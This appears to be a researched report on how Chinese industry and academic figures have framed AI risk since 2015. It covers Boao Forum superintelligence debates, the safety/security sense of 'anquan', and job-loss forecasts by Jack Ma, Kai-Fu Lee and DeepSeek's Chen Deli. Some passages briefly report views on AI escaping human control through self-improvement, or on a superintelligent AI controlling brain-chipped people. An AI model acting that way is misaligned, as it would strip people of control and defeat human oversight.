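# How Chinese industry and academic leaders have framed AI risk since 2015

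## Who speaks about AI risk in China, and how to read what they say

Chinese technology executives and scientists have spoken publicly since at least 2015 about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do to jobs, privacy, war and human control over machines. Their statements range from offhand remarks at conferences to joint declarations with Western researchers. Foreign governments and AI companies have a reason to read them closely, because China is the main rival of the United States in advanced AI and the fears of its leading figures partly affect what the two countries could agree to do. A framing is the way a speaker presents a risk, including what the danger is, how near it is, who causes it and who should act. Comparing these framings requires some background, because the speakers differ greatly in influence and all work in a one-party state that limits what they can say.

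### The company heads

Five of the executives lead, or once led, firms that were large well before chatbots: Robin Li (the search company Baidu), Jack Ma (the online retailer Alibaba), Pony Ma (Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat), Eric Xu (the telecoms equipment maker Huawei, where several executives take turns as chairman) and Liu Qingfeng (the speech-recognition firm iFlytek). Three more run younger companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. The economist Martin Chorzempa pointed out in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot both state that their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can; older Chinese texts often call it "strong AI".

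These eight are a small and unusually famous sample. Bloomberg Intelligence counted nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

### The scientists and policy scholars

The other group is made up of professors and heads of research institutes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the standing of several of them in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). An essay in the newsletter Logogram, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, profiles Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo.

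| Speaker | Post | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua University, Beijing | Winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, in Sheehan's judgement |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Helped start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978 |
| Gao Wen | Professor at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory | Sits on high-level government advisory bodies |
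| Huang Tiejun | Professor at Peking University; chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Has written about machines overtaking the human brain since 2015 |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Specialist in AI ethics; served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Former president of Baidu |
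| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Heads one of the most active centres of safety research in China |
| Xue Lan | Professor of technology policy at Tsinghua | Chair of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance |

Professors who speak about AI risk can also have ties to business or the state. Zhou worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com before moving to Shanghai. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells tools for protecting AI systems, which gives him some incentive to stress the dangers. The institutes in Beijing and Shanghai both have government backing, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to AI safety institutes abroad.

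### Why academics carry more weight than executives

Technology executives often dominate the American debate on AI policy, but Sheehan argues that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them while developing policy. In a 2023 series for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan traced the terms and concepts in China's AI regulations to academics, bureaucrats and journalists.

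The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, occasionally holds a "collective study session" at which a leading expert lectures on a subject. These sessions also send signals to lower officials and build consensus, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Gao Wen gave the lecture on AI in October 2018. Another professor, Zheng Nanning, lectured when the Politburo returned to the subject on 25 April 2025, according to CSIS's translation of the official account (2025). Some sessions influence policy. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives the example of a 2019 session on blockchain, which the industry ministry quoted in its guidance two years later.

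Executives also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Chinese developers worry less about what their models might be able to do in the future than about breaking today's rules, especially those on politically sensitive content. A company that breaks them can lose future business. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but does not publish the results. In the United States, by contrast, the heads of AI companies led the calls to slow development in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first prominent replies from China came from the foreign ministry and state newspapers.

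Sheehan's argument that professors have more influence than executives in the policy debate needs two qualifications. First, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that executives have gained influence since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and that Chinese leaders have since invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings. Second, the ministries have more power than either group. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. Sheehan warned in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) that the people best placed to talk with Americans often have little power inside the system. Yao and Xue both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but Sheehan could not tell whether it has any power beyond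 that of its members. Lee likewise finds that the scholars who work on extreme risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection against enemies and disorder. In the English translation of *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft law that circulated among Chinese legal scholars in March 2024, Article 4 commits the state to assuring "the safety of AI". "The security of AI" would be just as correct. The state could be promising AI that does not malfunction or escape human control, or AI that hackers, foreign powers and troublemakers cannot turn against the country. The translator says in a footnote that they chose between the two words case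 by case, and used "AI security" in Article 8.

The leadership's stock phrase has the same problem. China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, reports that President Xi Jinping asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan translates the first word as "safe/secure" and thinks the phrase for years had more to do with national security and sovereign control over the technology than with the technical safety of AI systems.

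The security sense of *anquan* can cover a great deal. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, examined standards that the internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Some of the 31 risks match international practice. But a set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville concludes that foreigners who think Chinese companies' promises of *anquan* refer only to runaway machines are missing half the meaning.

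The surrounding words usually show whether *anquan* means safety or security. The Party's Third Plenum decision of July 2024 mentions AI *anquan* close to food, drug and biological safety, which points to accidents and public emergencies. In an essay of September 2026 that Lee discusses, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, began with hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. When the context doesn't settle the meaning, keeping both is more honest than picking the one a Western reader expects.

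### Near-term and catastrophic risk

Near-term risk is harm from AI systems that exist or soon will, such as lost jobs, surveillance and fraud. Chinese experts close to the state have written about it at length. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024), Rogier Creemers summarises an article by two Chinese academics who feared that ChatGPT and similar systems would expose personal data, make crime easier and cause mass unemployment.

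Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Many of the scenarios involve loss of control (*shikong*), when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This might happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better.

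The two categories differ in timing and scale, but both include serious risks. Sheehan notes that some critics think talk of catastrophe distracts from existing harms, such as biased sentencing algorithms. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang Tiejun instead separates sudden dangers, which alarm everyone at once as the first atomic bomb did, from gradual ones that are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He puts the flood of low-quality text from language models in the second group. His division is a useful warning that a very large danger can develop too slowly to alarm anyone.

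### How to read a public statement

According to the Logogram essay, experienced speakers in China generally do not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and prominent figures occasionally repeat a message on instruction. Silence about a risk is therefore poor evidence that a person is unworried. For example, Colville cites a Western safety strategist whose list of catastrophic AI risks includes helping authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape opinion. Chinese company heads, whose chatbots must pass the regulator's tests before launch, are very unlikely to raise that danger in public, whatever they think of it.

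Within those limits people can speak fairly freely, especially on subjects where the leadership has not made up its mind, as has been the case with advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Western essays on advanced AI were freely available in China and covered by major technology and finance outlets, and inferred that the state had no coherent story of its own to impose. People have used this freedom to criticise AI hype as well as to warn about AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* documents open attacks on the hype by Robin Li, the Peking University professor Mei Hong and a regulator, even though the government treats AI as a national priority.

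People say different things in different settings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, officials and academics on the main stage used careful language, while smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents, according to an observer in DigiChina's *Forum*. Public and private statements can differ even more. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a slowdown as "fearmongering", but Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed growing concern in private conversation, and an interest in slowing down as one possible response.

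A speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience is better evidence of what someone thinks than a speech abroad. A speaker in London or Geneva may want to be included in international discussions or seen as one of the world's farsighted scientists, and warning about AI helps with both. That motive is weaker at home, when there is no English version and no foreign press. Most of the statements in the Logogram essay are domestic, which is the essay's main reason for doubting that they are a show for foreigners, though the wider dispute over sincerity is about more than language. Domestic speeches also reach the people whose opinions the Party has to take into account. They still can't be taken as fully candid, because the Party is listening too. Even leaked remarks may be shaped by their audience. The transcript that shows Liang Wenfeng's devotion to AGI, which Thompson discusses, comes from a closed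 meeting with investors who could fund him.

Some warnings partly follow a convention. Creemers observes that state-adjacent experts commonly describe a new technology, diagnose its gains and risks, and then prescribe what regulators should do. A list of dangers in a Chinese white paper is therefore weak evidence of alarm. The outlet also matters. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that runaway self-improvement in AI could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautioned that the article could be read as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

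What a speaker's institution does is better evidence of how seriously they take AI risk than what they say. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, and Zhou makes a similar appeal for balance. But Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research, while Zhou's laboratory does some of the best work in China on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

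### Main dates

Most of the dates up to July 2024 come from Sheehan. The release date of the 2025 framework comes from Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, and the dates of the 2026 events come from Sheehan and Zhuang.

- **March 2015:** Robin Li interviews Elon Musk and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum.
- **October 2018:** Gao Wen lectures the Politburo on AI.
- **2021:** Gao Wen and colleagues publish a paper on the dangers of AGI.
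- **October 2023:** Andrew Yao and Xue Lan join Western scientists in a paper on extreme AI risks.
- **July 2024:** The Third Plenum calls for a system to oversee AI safety.
- **December 2024:** Seventeen Chinese companies sign a pledge on AI safety.
- **15 September 2025:** China releases version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- **12 September 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development; Beijing objects within days.

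## Superintelligence at the Boao Forum, 2015 to 2017

The Boao Forum for Asia is an annual conference of politicians and business leaders on the southern Chinese island of Hainan. Between 2015 and 2017 it was one of the first places where Chinese technology leaders argued in public about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every mental task. Many of them accepted that machines might reach that level, but few treated it as a threat. The bluntest warnings came from two American guests.

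### Robin Li's breakfast with Musk and Gates

On 29 March 2015 Robin Li hosted a breakfast session with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. Musk compared AI to nuclear research. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, quoted him in *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015): "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult." Musk concluded that researchers should put vastly more effort into making AI safe than into advancing it, because the result could be equivalent to a nuclear meltdown. *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), in China Daily, reported Musk saying that he did not oppose AI but wanted developers to be careful and not to rush, even if the work took longer.

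Gates said he took the risk just as seriously, and recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a very intelligent machine need not have goals that people would like. He also gave a reason of his own, which 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes at length. Gates described the human brain as running a general method for turning experience into knowledge, but on terrible hardware. The brain is slow, has little memory and can pass on what it knows only by talking, and every new brain starts from nothing. Nobody had yet reproduced the method in software. Once somebody did, Gates expected the machine to reach "the superhuman level almost as soon as" it ran, since it would have none of the brain's handicaps and could read the whole internet. On this view, machines would spend little or no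 time at the human level, so that stage would give people little or no warning.

Liu apparently garbled that argument and credited it to Musk, as a remark about "mathematical models of the evolution of man". A China Daily reader would have learned that both men were worried, but little about why.

CSER, 33rd Square and Liu all report what Li's guests thought about the danger, but not what Li himself thought. Wan (2015) reports in *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes* that Li had just proposed a "China Brain" project, in which the government, and the People's Liberation Army in particular, would help make China a world leader in AI. Li was thus seeking the army's help with AI capability, whereas his guest Musk wanted safety research to run well ahead of capability. Gates commented on Li's plan at the breakfast, but his caution was about industrial policy. He said Japan's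 government had chosen goals that were too specific for its own computing programme in 1982.

Four years later, Milestone Magazine's *A Positive Position* (2019) contrasted Li with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could end the human race, and reported that Li saw more opportunities than threats. The article is a flattering profile that paraphrases Li, so it is weak evidence of what Li thought in 2015, though the view it reports fits the China Brain proposal.

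### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, was far less reticent. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he joined Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said that people who build AI products saw no "realistic path" from their current work to the disasters Musk and Hawking described. Siegel (2015) shared the interview on the website Robohub a month before the Boao breakfast.

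In his best-known line, also from 2015, Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil, for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) reproduces the long version, in which he also distinguished intelligence from sentience and allowed that there might be "a race of killer robots in the far future". He kept using the comparison for years. In an undated Quora answer, he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

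Ng never said that dangerous machines were impossible. When he repeated the line in San Francisco in March 2016, he said that he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he told an audience at Stanford's business school that sentient AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that the hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford GSB, 2017).

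Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars works only if there is time to react. A colony would fill up slowly, and people could start worrying about crowding some decades after the first landing. Gates expected no such interval between human-level and superhuman machines. The danger that he and Musk described also did not depend on a machine being sentient or evil, just as a reactor can melt down without any intent. Ng's argument was stronger on the technology of the day. Nearly all the economic value of AI then came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to give the right answer for a given input, such as whether an email is spam. It was not obvious how anyone would get from there to Gates's general learner. Ng said most of this in English, to American audiences, so his remarks show what the head of research at a leading Chinese company believed but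 were not really a contribution to a Chinese debate.

In February 2015, a translated American essay on superintelligence spread widely on WeChat. The essay compared the arrival of a superintelligent machine to that of an all-powerful god who might or might not be kind. William Yang Wang (2015), a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, responded that June with an article in a Chinese computing magazine on whether singularity theory was science or junk science. The singularity is the predicted moment when machines overtake people, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had dated to 2045. Wang complained that the theory had no precise mathematical statement, no testable measure and no repeatable experiment behind it, and that Kurzweil was selling longevity pills to his followers.

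Wang saw no need at all to worry about human safety. He pointed out that speech recognition still failed on children, old people and strong accents, and to show the limits of machine translation he printed a picture in which the English "translation" was the program's own error message. These were fair examples of how weak AI was in 2015, but very little evidence of how weak it would be in 2045.

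### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

Huang Tiejun of Peking University had reached a very different conclusion in a January 2015 article, before Ng's interview or the Boao breakfast. He asked whether people could create a "superbrain", a machine intelligence that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier. Engineers could build hardware that physically approximates the brain or simulate a brain on a computer.

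Huang thought the resulting machine could then overtake its makers because electronic components outperform living tissue and the data that machines learn from keep growing. A machine could also run indefinitely, cooperate with any number of others and improve itself. Because technology was advancing exponentially, he expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

Like Gates, Huang started from the brain, listed its physical handicaps and concluded that a machine without them would go further. Gates could not see why others did not find this a huge challenge for humanity. Huang was hopeful. He thought a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity could escape its bodily limits by merging into the superbrain's "even more magnificent" evolution.

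The hope assumes that a more powerful mind will also be more generous. The facts about hardware don't support this assumption, and Bostrom disputes it in his book. Huang knew that he might be too optimistic, and wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended by translating into classical Chinese Alan Turing's sentence about seeing only a short distance ahead but finding plenty there to do. Six years later he co-authored a paper on the dangers of AGI.

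The article is unusual because Huang shared Gates's view of the brain's handicaps and raised the possibility that machines would improve themselves, yet still regarded human beings as a stage that something better might follow. He did not consider it a catastrophe in itself for people to lose their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth.

### The televised debate after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game at which many people had expected humans to keep beating computers for years. On the evening of 24 March, nine days after the last game, the Boao Forum staged a television debate on robots and AI. Chen Weihong, an anchor at the state broadcaster CCTV, moderated. The panelists were Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek; Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou; Yuan Hui, founder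 of the chatbot maker Xiaoi; Hsiao-Wuen Hon, a vice-president of Microsoft; the AI researcher Ben Goertzel; and Ren Quan, an actor turned investor.

Four of the six thought AI would overtake human intelligence by 2045 or earlier, according to the forum's English summary, *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Four also thought machines would eventually be conscious. The summary does not list votes by name, but it identifies Hon and Wang as the doubters on the first question. In the forum's longer Chinese summary, they are also the two who reject machine self-awareness, so they were probably the minority on both questions.

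Most relied heavily on what machines could already do, citing AlphaGo's win and robots that marked school essays in English and Chinese better than teachers did. Goertzel went furthest, because he thought AI could take over any job and that its ultimate use would be to program other AI. He conceded that AlphaGo could do only one thing, whereas a person can learn a new game without anyone rewriting their brain, but he expected machines to close that gap soon.

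Hon and Wang replied that Go is the wrong kind of evidence. The methods behind AlphaGo suit any field with plenty of data and a clear way to score the result, but much of life consists of badly defined questions. Wang gave the example of the stock market, where a machine has the edge in very short trades, for which the relevant data are limited. It may not beat people over a day or a month, when the wider economy and insider dealing also affect prices. He had nonetheless predicted that AlphaGo would win five to nil. Hon argued that people write all of a computer's algorithms and set its goals, and that creativity remained human. He concluded that nobody needed to worry about computers becoming cleverer than people.

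The majority argued that babies are born with very little consciousness and acquire more by dealing with others. They suggested that machines might do the same by combining neural networks with the search technique AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. Their opponents answered that a program that appears to care about someone is only following its programming, and that a program able to answer millions of questions cannot decide to ask one.

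Yuan described a chatbot that his company ran on a dating service in 2004. One man exchanged 1,296 messages with it without noticing that he was talking to a machine. Yuan admitted that people had taught the chatbot everything it said, which somewhat supports the other side of the debate. But he was certain that robots would sooner or later become self-aware, and said that humanity was creating "a new species".

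Chen's programme also covered whether AI would one day rule people. Everyone agreed that people should not think of AI as a competitor. Some panellists expected it to become part of ordinary life, provided people kept everything under their control. Others imagined AI helping to keep order in human society and protecting people from disasters. Nobody in either summary objects to this idea, although an AI that keeps order among people has great power over them. Liu offered a different reassurance, arguing that AlphaGo's victory was also a case of humanity surpassing itself because people had built it.

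The televised panel of six was too small to represent Chinese industry, and one of the likely yes votes came from Goertzel, an American. The format also pushes guests to take sides. In another Boao session that afternoon, Wang had said that AI might first learn from people, then surpass them and then surpass evolution, but by the evening he was arguing that machines could never be as clever as the human brain.

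### 2017: limits before breakthroughs

A year later the mood at Boao was, if anything, more dismissive. At a session with scientists on 25 March 2017, Wang said that people are stupid but "machines are more stupid". Lu Bai, a professor at Tsinghua, answered "absolutely not" when asked whether AI was likely to replace people, arguing that machines lack emotion and higher thought. The forum's summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists among its key points that AI replaces people only in science fiction films. Shoucheng Zhang, a physicist at Stanford, did expect machine learning to reach the human level in time, but he was cheerful about it because machines might make people smarter in return.

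The danger received more attention that evening, at a round table of about 20 guests on life in 2045. Wang said a machine with feelings and self-awareness would frighten him. He thought it would be alive and might threaten human safety, but he also thought it was technically impossible and that people would not choose to build one anyway. Less than six years before ChatGPT appeared, he suggested that a machine able to express thoughts in writing would count as strong AI and might still be out of reach in 30 years.

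Wang makes explicit what Ng and Hon had half assumed, that a machine becomes dangerous by becoming conscious. Anyone who believes this can watch machines win at Go, mark essays and drive cars without much alarm, as long as the machines don't seem conscious. Those who expected machines to become conscious, such as Yuan, mostly imagined a companion or a successor. The business leaders among them also sold AI products, so they had a commercial reason not to describe a catastrophe.

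Two guests at the round table described dangers that don't depend on AI being conscious. Hu Song, who ran the company Haizhi, found it frightening to let an AI in the cloud steer every car, and wanted to keep such systems physically separate from the controls. The science fiction writer Hao Jingfang expected future AI to be networked. She argued that once people had chips in their brains, a superintelligent AI could control those people fairly easily, because it would control all the devices they were connected to.

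Liu Jiangfeng, the head of the phone maker Coolpad, wanted people to draw ethical boundaries before making any technical breakthrough in AI, and Chen Gang of the travel site Mafengwo said that the pace of AI development should stay under human control. The forum's summary, *2045 请回答* (2017), lists both demands among its main points, along with the judgement that AI was unlikely ever to become self-aware. The demands are close to what Musk had asked for at breakfast two years earlier, but the summary contains no proposal for who would draw the boundaries or slow development.

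## Job loss: from Jack Ma's debate with Elon Musk to the worries of 2026

Chinese executives had begun to talk about jobs before Andrew Ng complained in 2017 that hype about evil AI was covering up job losses. In December 2015, Baidu's Robin Li told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI would take over simple and repetitive work. China Daily's *Tycoons exchange views on building a cyberspace community of shared future* (2015) does not indicate what he thought would happen to the people who did that work. Li expected self-driving cars to be in commercial use within three to five years, and said he had spoken to Xi Jinping the day before about Baidu's test car. Less than nine years later, a public row over Baidu's driverless taxis helped persuade Chinese officials to take job losses seriously.

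### The debate in Shanghai

On 29 August 2019 Jack Ma, then still chairman of Alibaba, and Elon Musk talked on stage for 45 minutes at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They first disagreed about whether machines could outdo people. Musk said people wrongly picture AI as something like a smart human, when it will be much smarter than the smartest person they have ever met. Ma answered that people "can never create another thing that is smarter than human beings", according to the exchanges printed in Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019). He said computers might be more clever, because cleverness comes from knowledge, but that smartness comes from experience.

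Neither man argued the point well. Ma's distinction gives people an advantage only if machines cannot learn from experience, and AlphaGo had become a champion partly by playing against itself. Musk pointed to video games, which had gone in 40 or 50 years from two rectangles and a square to realistic worlds with millions of players. That is good evidence that computers improve quickly, but much weaker evidence that they will think better than people.

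Their views on jobs followed from this disagreement. The Shanghai newspaper SHINE reported Musk as saying that AI would make jobs pointless, and that the last one left would probably be writing AI software, until AI could write its own. Ma thought people would always have something to do. The human resources website People Matters reports two separate claims he made, that AI would leave plenty of jobs and that people would not need plenty of them anyway. The first rests on the history of earlier technological revolutions, which also frightened people and then created work. For the second, Ma said that electricity had given people free evenings to go dancing, and that AI would let them work three days a week for four hours a day. He expected robots to do the laborious parts of caring for the old, and the remaining human jobs to be about making people happier.

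Ma did not explain how people would earn a living from 12 hours' work a week. Gandolfo (2019) pointed out in *Jack Ma, Elon Musk Debate AI, Aliens and Mars at Shanghai Tech* that earlier that year Ma had promoted "996", the Chinese technology industry's habit of working from 9 am to 9 pm, six days a week. That schedule adds up to 72 hours, six times as long as the week he now predicted.

Ma said that he worried about education rather than jobs. He said schools still trained children for the industrial age, and that everyone would be in trouble unless that changed within 10 or 20 years. Musk replied that people would one day upload skills directly to their brains through Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Both men agreed that population decline would be a huge challenge.

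### Ma's earlier warnings

Two years earlier, Ma had sounded far gloomier. In April 2017 he told entrepreneurs in Zhengzhou that the next 30 years would bring "much more pain than happiness" and social conflict in every industry. According to Bloomberg's report of the speech, carried by TechCentral, he was talking mainly about the internet's effect on jobs, though he added that better AI and longer lives would also mean fewer jobs. He went further in a CNBC interview that June, saying that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War, the second had caused the Second World War, and the third was now under way. The Independent reported that he was telling heads of state to "move fast" and repair the roof while it still worked.

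Ma's history is imprecise, since factories and steam power had spread through much of Europe well before 1914. But he took the warning seriously enough to repeat it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019, as Retail Gazette's *Alibaba's Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* (2019) reported. Seven months later, he told Musk that AI was no threat.

Ma seems to have expected a painful few decades followed by an easier life all along, rather than changing his mind between the two speeches. In the CNBC interview, he also predicted a four-hour day and a four-day week and said that "humans will win", as Segarra (2017) recorded in *Jack Ma*. He emphasized the pain in Zhengzhou and the leisure in Shanghai, where he spoke to an audience from nearly 300 companies at an AI trade event. Quoting only one of the speeches therefore makes him look like either a pessimist or an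 optimist.

### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who used to run Google's business in China, wrote in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) that within 15 years AI would "technically be able to replace" 40 to 50 per cent of jobs in the United States. A review in Strategic Finance, an accountants' magazine, compared this with the worst American unemployment on record, 24.9 per cent in 1933.

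Kai-Fu Lee was less confident than Ma that new jobs would replace the old ones. He agreed that this had happened before, but told IEEE Spectrum in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that earlier revolutions took a century or longer, which gave people time to invent new kinds of work, while AI would allow about one generation. He also did not expect markets to correct themselves, because cheap workers would have no advantage over machines and companies with the most data would keep getting stronger. According to the Computer History Museum in California, he thought unemployment would take 20 to 25 years to level off.

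His remedy was a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who care for others, do community service or study. He preferred it to a universal basic income, which pays everyone unconditionally, because he thought people need work for its meaning as well as its pay. He feared that many people who received money but had no job would become depressed, and that some would turn to drugs or suicide. He imagined clinics in which AI made the diagnosis while a larger number of doctors, with less training, spent their time listening to patients.

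Kai-Fu Lee gave several quite different versions of his forecast of job losses from AI. *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* (Jason Ma, 2024) traces the earliest to 2017, and *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019) reports the one he gave on American television.

| Occasion | Share of jobs | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 2017 | About 50% of human jobs | About 10 years |
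| *AI Superpowers*, 2018 | 40–50% of American jobs, as a technical possibility | Within 15 years |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2018 | About 50% of the world's jobs "in danger" | 15, 20 or 30 years |
| *60 Minutes*, January 2019 | 40% of the world's jobs | 15 years |

The 2017 version of Kai-Fu Lee's forecast runs to 2027, and nothing like it has happened in China. The state newspaper Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) links to an official count of 10.52 million new urban jobs in the first nine months of 2026. That count does not show how many jobs disappeared, but an economy that had lost half its work would look very different. Lee had already called his forecast "uncannily accurate" in March 2024, but his evidence was that other people had come to agree with his timetable after ChatGPT, not data on jobs.

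The book's version is harder to refute because it runs until 2033 and concerns what machines could do. Employers also consider cost. A Chinese clothing manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that his automated line stood idle because it was too expensive to start up and his experienced workers made better clothes. In *China on AI Job Loss*, ChinaTalk writer Stephen G. cites him as an example of how cheap labour slows automation.

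Like Robin Li, Kai-Fu Lee thought repetitive work was the most exposed, because the AI of the day recognised patterns but could not create or plan. His examples in the IEEE Spectrum interview were truck-driving, telemarketing, dishwashing, fruit picking and assembly-line work. Much office work is also repetitive, and in 2024 he said AI would probably eliminate white-collar jobs faster than blue-collar ones. Faster white-collar losses would matter for China because its young graduates were already struggling to find work.

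### Why officials began to worry

Sheehan has twice asked roughly a dozen influential members of China's AI policy community to rank seven AI risks for the coming decade. Jobs ranked sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when they were almost tied with misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, and a dozen people are too few to measure opinion. But the respondents inform regulation and company policy, and concern about jobs also rose in official documents.

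Sheehan explains the earlier calm partly by guessing how a generation of officials thinks. A typical senior official is about 60 and has lived through constant upheaval. State firms laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, yet China's output per person grew 25-fold from 1980 to 2020. Officials could reasonably have concluded that people adapt as long as the economy keeps growing, and that they would adapt to AI too. Ma made the same argument from history, but this version draws on more recent events.

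In a letter published in June 2024, a Wuhan taxi company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood. The letter was more about ride-hailing apps than Baidu's robotaxis. A couple of weeks later, one of the robotaxis hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

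Several influential people independently told Sheehan that the episode changed official thinking about AI and jobs, an effect he found out of proportion to the cause. One person had also told him that drivers paralysed the service by repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan found no record of this, but thought that, if true, it would help explain the reaction, since organised protest over economic grievances alarms the Party more than almost any online complaint. The explanation doesn't depend entirely on this rumour, which may be false.

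The economy had also weakened. After the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, many workers took pay cuts or stopped getting promoted. In August 2025 unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not in school reached 18.9 per cent, the highest figure since the statistics office changed its method in 2023. Weak growth probably explains most of this, but AI gave people a new reason to worry.

### Chen Deli and Liu Qingfeng

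In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave the starkest warning from a Chinese AI company, at the same Wuzhen conference where Robin Li had been untroubled ten years earlier. Chen was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He expected AI to help people in the short term but threaten jobs within five to ten years. In ten to twenty years, it could take over the rest of human work, and technology companies would have to act as "defenders" of society, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025).

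Chen described the present as a "honeymoon phase", in which AI still has too many limits to replace most people. When it ends, he said, "Humans will be completely freed from work" (quoted by Tech360.tv). This is close to what Ma had promised in Shanghai, but Chen thought it would "shake society to its core". He also said the AI revolution would have succeeded if it replaced the vast majority of jobs, so he was warning about his own industry's goal. His one concrete request was that AI companies tell the public which jobs would disappear first.

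Officials had already raised AI's risk to employment by the time Chen spoke that November. The government's "AI+" plan, published in August, had called for assessments of that risk, and the government organised the conference. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, wrote that Chen had touched on a topic Beijing had spent years trying to bury, but this was no longer quite true. Chen's timetable was, however, more drastic than anything in an official document.

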